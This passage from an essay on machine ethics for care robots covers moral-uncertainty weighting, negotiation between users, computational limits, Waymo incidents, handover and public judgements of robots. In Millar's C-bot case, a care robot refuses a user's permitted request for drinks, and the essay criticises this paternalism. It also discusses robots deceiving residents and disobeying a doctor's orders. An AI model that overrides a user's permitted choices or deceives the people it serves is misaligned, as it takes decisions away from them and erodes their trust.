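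The arithmetic is similar, but the comparison works against them. The Berkeley weights reflect where men and women applied. Anyone asking whether departments favoured men would still have to look at each department, because the overall rate would be misleading. By the same reasoning, the robot should trust the comparison within each theory and save the insulin. If it used the same credences for both rooms, the insulin would always score exactly one point higher, with 2.2 to 1.2 under the first set and 3.61 to 2.61 under the second.

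A better defence of saving the patient is that the insulin ranks higher under both theories only because of the same shaky forecast, so their agreement is weak evidence. But that doubt should then lower the insulin's score. Suppose the blockade is as likely as not to end, and that the insulin would score 4 points less under each theory if it did. The insulin's expected scores then fall from 1 and 4 to −1 and 2. Saving the patient now ranks higher under both theories, so the robot can do it without overriding either one. With the original credences, the patient scores 1.2 and the insulin 0.2.

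The reversal therefore looks like a fault in action-specific weights, which treat uncertainty about a fact as uncertainty about a theory. A robot with little computing power may not know how likely the blockade is to end, but the 0.1 was also an estimate. A designer who keeps these weights could at least have the robot alert a person whenever it is about to choose an action that every theory ranks below the alternative.

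### Letting emotions choose the framework

Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, proposed a very different way to choose between methods, in a project at Georgia Tech and Penn State. Their robot would draw on utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's prima facie duties. When these lead to different actions, moral emotions such as guilt, shame and empathy would determine which one governs. The robot could estimate these emotions in the people involved or simulate its own.

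The proposal uses two activities in which a kind robot might deceive someone. In one, the robot plays a game with a child and could lose on purpose. In the other, it teaches an older person to sort pills and could deceive them to make the task less frustrating, at some risk to safety. Ethics experts would work out what each framework recommends in a series of written situations, and the robot would look for the situation most similar to its own rather than derive recommendations from the theories itself.

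For simulated empathy, the formula is

Empathy = a × (β − θ)

Here β is the situation's power to induce empathy, θ is the robot's threshold, and a, between 0 and 1, reflects how necessary an empathic response is. With invented values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 for β, θ and a, the robot's empathy would be 0.25. This measures how strong the emotion should be. Deciding which framework a given emotion should favour is a separate and much harder problem.

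Arkin and colleagues argue that emotions guide people's moral judgements and that a robot should protect people's dignity. A resident's distress is relevant to how the robot responds to her refusal, but it doesn't show which ethical theory is correct. If someone learning to sort her heart tablets keeps making mistakes and gets upset, the robot has reason both to comfort her and to be honest with her. If the robot becomes more willing to deceive her when she is frustrated, it will deceive her just when she most needs to know about her mistakes. The robot may also misread her, since conditions such as Parkinson's disease can make a person's face less expressive.

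The researchers planned to compare the robot's choices with those of ethics experts and of 100 to 200 members of the public. That would provide some check on the switch, although the two groups may disagree about whether to let a child win. A resident would find it very hard to predict the switch. She might hear the truth on Monday and a comforting lie on Tuesday, much as the title of an extended abstract on the proposal suggests, *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*. It would be safer for the robot to respond to distress by slowing down or calling a nurse, while keeping its rule against deception.

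### Negotiating between users

A robot can also let the people it serves decide what should count in each situation. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that is helping one person when another asks for help. Each user's ethical profile ranks from 1 to 5 how much priority various kinds of people should get in a given context. The robot negotiates on behalf of both users, taking each one's perspective in turn.

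In their example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. The relevant ranks are:

| Give priority to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

The person who interrupts makes the first offer. Bob's offer is that he is elderly, which is worth 2 by Alice's ranks. Her needs are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot rejects his offer on her behalf. It then makes an offer for her, revealing one of her conditions at a time. By Bob's own ranks, her child is worth 5 and his age only 4, so he gives way. If neither side gives way, the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served. An emergency can override the negotiation at any point.

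The design grew out of *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025), in which two robots, each acting for its own user, negotiate over something only one can use, such as a lift. The robots exchange offers but never their users' profiles, and they delete the offers afterwards. Memon and colleagues invented ten people, with different ranks for an airport and a hospital, and ran all 45 pairs four times in each setting on two real robots. The robots agreed in 77.8 per cent of the airport runs and 73.3 per cent of the hospital runs, in 0.67 seconds on average. The result depended on the setting for 16 of the 45 pairs.

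One of those pairs was an earlier Alice and Bob, an injured pregnant athlete and a retired teacher. They reached no agreement at the airport, but Bob gave way at the hospital. If each of their conditions counts under the obvious heading in Bob's hospital profile, her needs score 14 and his score 13. If hers had scored one point less, he would not have given way, so such results are hard to predict even for someone who knows the profiles.

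Reichert and colleagues tested their single robot in simulation, also with ten invented users. They worked out the correct results by hand for all 45 pairs of users, with each person in turn interrupting the other, and the robot's decisions matched all 90. Decisions usually took between 1 and 1.6 seconds, even with 100 entries in each profile. RobEthiChor's results also matched a list its designers had prepared by hand. These are good tests of whether the software follows the profiles, but neither evaluation used real users' profiles, and they cannot show whether real people would consider the results fair.

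Adding up ranks has weaknesses that these tests would not reveal. Someone with several minor needs can outscore someone with one serious need. A user who ranks his own condition 5 and everything else 1 will rarely have to give way, and generous users will often give way to him. Reichert and colleagues apply each user's ranks equally to everyone and verify some emergencies, for instance by scanning a boarding pass, but they leave fully strategic behaviour to future work.

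Considerate users cause a subtler problem. Suppose an elderly man gives parents a 5 and old people a 1, and a mother does the opposite. Each would let the other go first. The robot accepts the first offer that succeeds, so whoever interrupts gets the robot. Reichert and colleagues found that the same user won regardless of who interrupted, so their invented users apparently included no pair like this.

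Of all these designs, negotiation gives users the most control over the switch between methods, because they set the ranks for each context themselves and can change them. But nobody can check a particular result without seeing someone else's profile and medical conditions, which the system deliberately hides. A resident who loses the robot to her neighbour has to trust that the neighbour needed it more. Staff could audit a sample of decisions in confidence.

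Residents could reasonably negotiate whom the robot helps first after lunch, but not whether the nurse is told about a refused heart tablet, because the nurse's duty of care doesn't depend on how highly anyone ranks it. Both systems exclude laws and regulations from the negotiation, and a care home should exclude its nurses' duties too.

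## Acting in rich and uncertain settings

A setting is rich when many people, facts and effects bear on what a robot should do. It is uncertain when the robot lacks some of the facts or cannot tell how likely the possible results are. If a resident refuses her tablet while alone in her room, the robot has a fairly simple problem. The problem is harder if she refuses it in the day room, where her son may be visiting, another resident may be calling for help, and the nurse may be new. Most social settings are both rich and uncertain, which causes different problems for rules, predictions and contextual judgement.

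Ten people in a room form 45 pairs whose claims might conflict, and rules written for one resident and one nurse settle few of those conflicts. A robot that predicts outcomes has to compare things with no common unit, such as the son's peace of mind and his mother's privacy. A robot that uses contextual judgement has to pick out the one or two people, among the ten, who have anything to do with the tablet.

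A robot may lack facts that matter to its decision. When the resident refuses her medicine, for example, it may not know that she feels sick, or that her doctor halved the dose by telephone that afternoon. A rule about refusals gives the same answer either way. An outcome-based robot can at least represent its uncertainty as a probability, if someone can supply one. Contextual judgement suffers most, because it depends on the particulars and nothing alerts the robot when one is missing.

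The effects of an action can also continue for a long time. The robot tells the nurse about the refusal, the nurse mentions it to the son, and the son decides that his mother should move to the dementia unit. If a robot predicts each of five such steps correctly 90 per cent of the time, it gets the whole chain right only 59 per cent of the time. A robot that follows a rule doesn't have to predict the chain, but it reports the refusal however badly reporting has turned out for this family before. A nurse who knows the son may foresee his decision, but a robot that moves on to the next room seldom finds out how its earlier choices turned out, so it has little to learn from.

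Norms also change, sometimes within a day. During an outbreak of a stomach bug, for example, looking in on a neighbour becomes careless rather than kind. A written rule stays the same until somebody rewrites it, but staff can read it and see that it is out of date. It is harder to tell that a numerical penalty, such as 3 for lost privacy, is out of date, because the number doesn't show which norm it came from. It is harder still with a pattern that a model learned from thousands of older cases.

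### The frame problem

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it has not worked out that moving the wagon will bring the bomb along.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans as well as the intended ones. It establishes that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working on a proof about the turning of the wheels when the bomb goes off. So they build R2D1, which can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room, apparently doing nothing. It is adding thousands of implications, each of which it has found irrelevant, to a list of things to ignore when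 the bomb goes off again.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named the frame problem in 1969, but they meant the narrower problem of describing in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Dennett used the term for the general difficulty of taking account of what matters without first examining everything that doesn't. A care-home robot could repeat R1's mistake by taking away the tray with a refused tablet on it when the resident's hearing aid is on the same tray.

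Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons extended the problem to morality in *What Does the Frame Problem Tell us About Moral Normativity?* (2009). Almost any fact can turn out to be morally relevant, yet people usually cope without a search like R2D1's. Horgan and Timmons argue that people therefore don't need exceptionless general principles to master morality, and that such principles probably can't capture all of morality anyway. The first conclusion is easier to accept than the second, since exceptionless principles could hold even if people don't consult them, just as the laws of physics hold for golfers who never think about them. But a designer needs only the first conclusion to see that a robot that tests every fact against every principle on a longer list will repeat R2D1's failure.

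Language models have eased the problem a great deal. A current model that reads about the wagon will point out the bomb at once, without considering the walls. It has learned from an enormous amount of text which facts tend to matter in which situations, so it doesn't run out of time in everyday cases. It can still miss things, as Gemini often did in NormAct until people described the relevant facts. Unlike R2D1, which could have listed everything it had decided to ignore, a model that overlooks the hearing aid leaves no such record, so staff cannot check afterwards whether it considered the hearing aid.

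### How much computation each method needs

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studied how the work of moral decision-making grows with the size of the problem. He first simplifies the consequentialist's task by assuming an oracle that instantly gives the value of any course of action. Picking the best of n single actions then takes only n questions. But actions can be combined, and the value of a combination need not be the sum of the values of its parts. Order also matters, since reminding a resident and then telling the nurse is different from telling the nurse first.

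| Possible actions | Combinations | Combinations in every order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

At a million questions a second, the last figure would take about 210,000 years. With four actions, the robot would finish almost immediately.

Computer scientists classify problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. An amount is "polynomial" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³.

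| Class | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| NP | Yes-or-no problems for which a computer can verify a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence |
| co-NP | The same, but for verifying a "no" |
| #P | Problems of counting how many solutions an NP problem has |
| PSPACE | Yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

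A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time.

In a 2020 analysis that Stenseke cites, Lindner and others found that a program can check a plan against deontological principles in linear time, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check. The same task is co-NP-complete for principles of avoiding harm and PSPACE-complete for utilitarianism.

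Uncertainty makes prediction harder still. Programs often represent causes and effects as a Bayesian network, a chart showing which events influence which and how strongly. Calculating an exact probability from an arbitrary network is #P-complete, and even approximating it is NP-hard. When a robot cannot observe everything, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete if it plans over a fixed number of steps, and undecidable if there is no limit on how far ahead it must plan.

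One of Stenseke's examples is a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, who misbehave when nobody is watching. A care-home robot has the same problem at night, when residents' conditions change while it is in other rooms. Finding the best schedule for such problems is PSPACE-hard. Determining whether the best schedule achieves anything at all is also PSPACE-hard, which rules out any general guarantee of finding a schedule close to the best.

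Rules look far better in this comparison. A robot that has stored an action for every input can respond in the same short time however many rules it has. But Stenseke points out that this assumes the robot has recognised the input correctly and that the stored action is always right. Rules are quick to apply because someone has already done the slow work of deciding what the robot should do for each input, and in a rich setting nobody can do this for every input.

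Contextual judgement needs enough cases to learn from. One result in learning theory gives a number that is sufficient, assuming that one of the patterns the robot considers is correct:

m = (1 ÷ ε) × ln(|H| ÷ δ)

Here m is the number of cases, ε is the error rate the designer will accept, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding that rate. |H| is the number of patterns the robot considers, and ln is the natural logarithm. A robot might describe each case by 20 yes-or-no features, such as "visitor present", with ε and δ both set at 5 per cent. If every pattern requires some features, excludes others and ignores the rest, there are about 3.5 billion patterns, and 500 cases are enough. If any combination of features can have any verdict, as an extreme particularist might hold, the formula gives about 14.5 million cases. Only about a million different cases are possible, so the robot would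 mostly be memorising them. Learning therefore depends on assumptions about which patterns to consider, and Stenseke thinks the real difficulty is justifying those assumptions morally.

None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to the New York Times's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October, but P versus NP remains open. The count of plans is arithmetic, and the undecidability result needs no unproven assumption. Stenseke assumes that P and NP differ when he concludes that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. The refutation does affect one remark in his introduction, where he treats everything slower than polynomial time as exponential or worse. If P and NP differ, 3-SAT is a counterexample, because the time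 it takes falls between polynomial and exponential.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is right if perfect means finding the best action in every possible situation, but people cannot do that either. The results describe worst cases, and many real problems are small or have a simple structure. A robot may also look after residents well without solving the scheduling problem, for example by visiting every room once an hour.

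### Driverless cars and closed roads

Driving is a social activity too. Drivers let each other merge, pull aside for ambulances and obey a police officer's hand signal even when it contradicts the traffic light. Robotaxis now operate at a far larger scale than any care robot, so they provide the best evidence of what happens when a mostly predictable setting briefly becomes unpredictable.

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California barred Waymo from state freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and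 it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

Waymo had already tried to correct the problem after its cars drove into construction zones in May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars passed ramp-closure signs and that a recall followed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) notes that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective action. In November the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives two reasons, the closed lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car could enter a closed lane because it did not detect the cones, did not classify them as a closure, or found a gap that looked like a way through. Each cause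 would need a different repair, which may be why exceptions of this kind are hard to fix one at a time.

The same cars have a very good safety record. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's rate of crashes that people would typically report to the police was 68 per cent lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. Waymo counts 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and its own analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), finds 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had.

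Both the record and the ban are reasonable. An average over millions of miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, and a car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. The institute's data also end before Waymo's passenger service reached the freeways in 2025. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample there was relatively small. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco may reflect a richer setting, different human drivers or both. A care home that reads about a robot's excellent average should also ask how it behaved on the few evenings when something unusual happened.

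### Asking first

A robot that does not know enough to choose can often get more information first. In the original tablet calculation, the robot knew the probability p that a missed dose would cause a harm scored as 100. Suppose it now knows only that p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.10, depending on the drug. It can accept the refusal or tell the nurse. Telling the nurse always prevents the harm but has a downside scored as 3 on the same scale.

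| Chance of harm | Accept the refusal | Tell the nurse | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3 | 2 |

Without more information, the robot should tell the nurse, at a cost of 3. If it checks the medication record first, it can accept the refusal when the risk is low and tell her only when the risk is high, at an average cost of 2. Checking is therefore worth up to 1. In general,

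value of asking = min E[C(a)] − E[min C(a)]

where C(a) is the cost of action a, E means the average over what the robot might learn, and min means the lowest figure among the available actions. The first term is the cost of choosing before the answer arrives, and the second is the cost of choosing after.

Information has no value here unless it could change what the robot does. The robot would tell the nurse whether p were 0.05 or 0.10, so it would gain nothing by checking which was right. Errors in the record also quickly reduce the value of checking it. Checking is worth 0.55 if the record is right 90 per cent of the time, and nothing if it is right less than about 78 per cent of the time.

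The robot's choice of source matters too. Checking the record doesn't disclose the resident's refusal to anyone, but asking the nurse how serious it would be to miss this tablet more or less tells her that the resident refused it. The resident is the best source on why she refused, but if the robot asks her three times, she may reasonably feel that it is pressing her to give in.

Asking can also fail when every robot asks at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares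 Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The power cut also affected mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of cars could freeze after an earthquake or a fire.

Asking was probably sensible for any one car, but the calculation above treats the burden of asking as fixed, and here it grew with every car that asked. The same could happen in a care home. If a nurse takes three minutes to deal with a robot's question, five questions an hour take up a quarter of her time. If a stomach bug leads thirty residents to refuse their tablets within an hour, the questions take ninety minutes, just when she is busiest. The robots could group their questions and ask about the dangerous drugs first.

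### When stopping does harm

A confused robot in an empty corridor is usually right to stop, but how long it can safely stay there depends on what it is blocking. If carrying on has an expected harm of 1 unit, and standing in somebody's way does 0.1 units of harm a minute, stopping is better only if help arrives within ten minutes. A car might therefore have been right to stop on a normal day, when it could expect an answer in seconds, but wrong to stop during the power cut.

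In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman describes crossing a busy road in Pittsburgh in her wheelchair and finding a delivery robot standing still on the kerb ramp she needed on the far side. The lights were about to change, and she had to force her chair up over the kerb to get out of the road. The University of Pittsburgh paused its trial of the robots. To foresee the danger, the robot's designers would have needed to know who depends on the ramp. Otherwise, a stationary robot at a crossing may have looked safest to them, since it could not run into anybody.

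A stop can also come too late or in the wrong place. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 miles an hour and got out. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, the car braked hard but ran onto the boy's foot at four miles an hour and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. His foot was not broken. Braking was right, and staying put may have been defensible because driving forward could have hurt him more, but a human driver could have got out and looked.

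Stopped robots can also trap each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the streets might have meant moving particular cars first. Coordinating that order is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

Designers should therefore choose a safe state for each task, which may not be standing still. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, Smart Cities Dive reports. A robot helping someone out of a chair should lower them back into it before stopping. When someone refuses a dose, waiting is harmless with most vitamins but dangerous with insulin. If the robot waits at the bedside until it is sure what to do, the person will miss the dose, just as if the robot had decided to withhold it.

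### Simple fallbacks and handover

A robot can fall back on a simple rule when its usual method becomes unreliable. Treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop is a good rule of this kind, because any driver can understand it and it doesn't require predictions about the power supply. By the stable-world principle, elaborate prediction also has the least advantage over a simple rule in an unstable setting. In the tablet example, the robot might tell the nurse about every refused drug on the pharmacist's list whenever it cannot reach the medication record. It would report some refusals unnecessarily, but only until the connection returns.

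A fallback works only if the robot can tell when to use it. A missing network connection or a dark signal is easy to detect, but a closed lane with a gap in the cones is harder because the car may keep driving as if nothing were wrong. Designers can add triggers that do not depend on understanding the situation, such as switching to the fallback whenever two sensors disagree or a person physically blocks the robot's way.

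Handover, which passes the decision to a person, puts demands on that person. IIHS distinguishes cars that can do all the driving under certain conditions from partly automated ones whose drivers must stay ready to take over. Supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, so people's attention fades, and many trust the car too much. A nurse who has approved forty sensible proposals from a robot in one night may well approve the forty-first without reading it. The home can reduce this risk by having the robot settle routine cases itself and ask her only when her answer could change what happens.

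The nurse also needs enough information to decide. A message such as "Mrs Hall refused her 8 p.m. heart tablet, said she felt sick, and the next safe time is 10 p.m." gives her the main details and the deadline, whereas "Resident refused medication" would leave her to find these out herself. The designers must settle in advance what the robot will do if nobody replies by the deadline, because the nurse may be with a dying patient. The robot could call a second nurse, and then the doctor on duty, rather than keep waiting while nobody makes the decision.

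### Choices that belong to the user

Some decisions should be left to the person the robot serves instead of its designers or supervisors. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (Millar, 2016) gives the example of Mia, an alcoholic who has broken her pelvis and an arm. She rents a care robot, C-bot, so that she can leave hospital early. When she keeps asking for drinks, C-bot decides that she has had enough and refuses to bring more, although she would fetch the drink herself if she could walk.

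A manufacturer may have good reasons to limit what its robot serves, including legal liability. Millar replies that how much a user drinks in her own home is a hard moral case, with no objective answer and serious consequences for her. A robot that settles such a case without her input acts as her moral proxy, making moral choices on her behalf without her consent. Doctors once did the same to patients, a practice medicine has since rejected as paternalism. Millar sees little reason to think it acceptable for an engineer if it is wrong for a doctor.

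He accepts some paternalism. Once a patient has agreed to a course of treatment, a nurse can make many decisions within it without asking again. By the same reasoning, a resident who has agreed to reminders has let the robot choose a convenient moment for them, but she has not agreed to let it hide the tablet in her food.

The claim that hard cases have no objective answer is controversial, but the argument doesn't need it. Even if there were a correct amount for Mia to drink, that would not entitle C-bot to enforce it. Her addiction is a more serious difficulty, because it may weaken the capacity to choose that Millar wants to protect. C-bot could also know something she does not, such as that alcohol is dangerous with her new painkillers. It should at least tell her before she decides, which still leaves the choice to her.

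The argument is also weaker when the choice puts someone else at risk. In another of Millar's cases, a driverless car must either hit a child or swerve into a tunnel wall and kill its passenger, Sarah. He suggests she might choose to sacrifice herself. But another passenger might choose to sacrifice the child, and it is much less clear that a passenger should get to make that choice. In a poll he cites, 77 per cent of respondents said engineers should not decide such a case, and they split almost evenly between leaving it to the user and to lawmakers. Millar warns that majority opinion does not settle how the car should be designed.

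A self-driving car cannot consult anyone in the last second before a crash, so it must get the user's views beforehand. A care-home robot usually has time to ask. A resident may refuse her heart drug, as long as she understands what she is refusing. But it is not entirely up to her whether the nurse hears about the missed dose, because the nurse has duties of her own. The robot should therefore tell the resident, before she decides, that the nurse will find out.

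## How people judge robots that keep or break rules

A resident who learns that the robot will tell the nurse she refused her tablets may think that fair, or she may start hiding them under her pillow. Designers therefore need to know how people will judge a robot's behaviour. If residents and staff cannot predict what the robot will do, they cannot rely on it. If its behaviour offends them, they will work around it or switch it off. They also have to be able to correct it, so it matters whom they hold responsible. A person who is blamed can respond by changing their behaviour, but blaming a robot changes nothing unless the robot learns from criticism or the complaint reaches someone who can rewrite its rules.

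Approval is a poor test of whether a choice was right. Busy nurses might approve of a robot that hides tablets in residents' yoghurt because it saves them time, but the robot would still be deceiving the residents. People who answer surveys also seldom have to live with the result. Their answers are more useful for identifying which good rules a care home will have to explain before people accept them.

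### The runaway train

Much of this research uses one story, set in a coal mine. A repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" sees that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering. If nobody acts, the train will hit a wall and all four will die. Switching it to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. A strict rule against killing forbids switching the train, while comparing the outcomes favours it.

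Malle, Scheutz and colleagues published their first results with this kind of story in 2015. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), which summarises the early experiments, reports that people thought the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human, and far fewer called it wrong when a robot made it. They blamed humans considerably more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed robots almost as much for leaving it as for switching it. People seemed to want robots to be utilitarians. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found an even sharper contrast in three more studies, where people blamed robots more for inaction than for action.

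In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) distinguish norm judgements, about what someone may or must do, from blame judgements, which people make after the act and which also depend on the agent's intentions, reasons and ability to prevent the harm. The researchers expected norms to vary between cultures more than blame does. In their first experiment, 503 people in Japan read about a human or a robot facing a trolley dilemma. Participants said whether switching the train was morally permissible, learned what the agent had decided, and then rated the agent's blame from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible". A second experiment ran simultaneously in Japan and the United States. Norms differed somewhat between the countries, but people in both blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine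 why a human would hesitate to kill someone, but find a robot's hesitation harder to understand.

Some people won't blame a robot at all. Of the 240 Japanese participants who read about a robot, 39 (16 per cent) rejected it as a target of moral judgement, for instance because they saw it as only a machine or held its designers responsible. In three American studies, an average of 32 per cent did so. An average blame score is a poor measure of these people's views.

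The early finding that people expect robots to sacrifice one person for several has not held up well, at least for this story. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, report that Malle and colleagues found similar norms for humans and robots across thirteen studies, published in *Cognition* in 2025, though people still blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. Chen and Xie's own experiment, with 1,002 American adults in August 2025, also found no clear difference in norms. The same share of people, 71.1 per cent, called switching the train permissible for the repairman and for the robot. Slightly more people said that the robot should switch it (78.7 per cent) than said that the repairman should (73.1 per cent). The margin of error on that gap is about 7.5 points either way, so the result is consistent with a moderate difference or none.

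Results differ in other dilemmas. Chen and Xie cite work in which saving the group requires using the victim as a means, and more people wanted robots than humans to make the sacrifice. In work on allocating scarce resources, people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of total welfare. It would be hard to infer a general preference for utilitarian robots from these results.

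The blame gap may depend on the case. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that breaking a norm increased blame about equally for humans and machines. Possibly the results differ because either choice at the switch breaks some norm, so people may assign blame by whose reasons they can understand. Meier and colleagues also found that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. If a nurse ignores the robot's message about a heart tablet, staff who blame the robot may blame her too little, or the reverse.

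Blame for inaction is a particular problem for robots because designers so often make stopping the safe default. A robot that obeys a privacy rule and waits outside a bedroom while a resident lies on the floor could be blamed more than a nurse who did the same. This example extrapolates from a scenario involving a train and four deaths, so a care home shouldn't rely on it heavily.

### When people think about the programmers

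Chen and Xie gave two more groups the same story but added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. One group judged the robot, and the other judged the engineers for programming it to switch the train.

| Whom people judged | Permissible to switch | Should switch |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
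| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers lowered approval on both questions. The largest gap, 13.4 points, is between what people thought the robot should do and what they thought engineers should program it to do. Chen and Xie describe the judgements about programming as markedly more rule-based, but the effect is modest. Nearly two-thirds of people still wanted the engineers to program the sacrifice. Neither new group's answers about what should happen differed significantly from those of the group that judged the repairman.

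Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may dislike turning a tragic exception into a rule for every future case, or they may dislike giving such a decision to a machine at all. A language model sorted participants' written reasons by theme. The view that robots lack moral agency appeared in 7.6 per cent of answers about the robot, and in 12.4 per cent when the story mentioned its programmers. It appeared in only 5.6 per cent of answers from people who judged the engineers, although that group was the least willing to have the train switched. The objection to turning an exception into a rule seems to explain that group's judgments better.

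If that is right, care homes should expect more objections to a robot's written rules than to the behaviour those rules produce, because publishing a rule reminds people that someone chose it. Relatives who would forgive a robot for leaving a resident alone on one chaotic evening may be appalled by a written rule requiring it to leave. Homes should still publish the rules, because people cannot correct rules they have not seen. It is unclear whether people would judge a robot less harshly if it had learned the same behaviour from data, because the story did not specify how the engineers had programmed the robot.

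Some people also answered the two questions differently. Of the 333 people who called switching the train impermissible, 89 said it should still happen. They may have meant that killing the miner remains a wrong even when it is the best option left, much as Ross thought a broken promise always counts against an act. A designer who asked only one of the two questions would misunderstand these 89 people.

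### Nurses and unwilling patients

Forced medication is closer to the problems a care home faces than the runaway train dilemma is. Psychologists led from the University of Helsinki studied how people judge it in a field study with 30 people and four experiments with 2,150. In their story, a doctor orders a human or advanced robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force, and the nurse either obeys or respects the patient's refusal.

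People were more accepting of nurses who respected the refusal, whether human or robot. They accepted force more readily from a human nurse than from a robot. These findings held in further experiments that varied how competent the robot seemed, whether the patient lived or died afterwards, and whether the supervision was fully automated. The refusal itself seems to have mattered to participants, since people who cared only about results would presumably have judged differently when the patient's fate changed. In the survey about refused medicine, Americans who chose rules for a robot had also ruled out restraint.

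The researchers conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of principles such as autonomy, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. A robot with a flat rule against force would refuse the same order without weighing any principle, and participants could not tell the two kinds of robot apart. The results also don't show that people would welcome disobedience in general. For example, people might object to a robot that defied a doctor on principle by withholding a prescribed painkiller because it thought the patient took too many.

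In another experiment, 524 people judged a case almost identical to the refused tablet. A patient refuses medication, and a human or robot caregiver either accepts the decision or puts the patient's health first. People found it more acceptable to respect the refusal and saw the caregiver who did so as warmer, but also as less competent and less trustworthy. If a care home's robot respected refusals, asking relatives only whether they approved of it would not reveal this lower trust.

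People also judge machines more harshly than humans for decisions that involve no force. In eight experiments with 5,837 participants, people approved less of a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor made it than when a human doctor did. The gap depended on how automated the decision was and on the patient's autonomy. It arose partly because people thought the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself, so a more competent system that gave its reasons might narrow the gap. The gap over forced medication persisted however competent the robot seemed, which suggests that making the robot more skilled would not make people comfortable with it using force.

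### Refusing because of a role

A robot sometimes has to refuse an improper request, such as when a resident asks which tablets her neighbour takes. The roboticist Tom Williams, the engineering ethicist Qin Zhu and their colleagues study two ways for the robot to respond. It can appeal to a rule by saying that it must not share medical information. Or it can appeal to a role by saying that anyone who helps look after people keeps their medicines private, or that a good neighbour would ask the woman herself.

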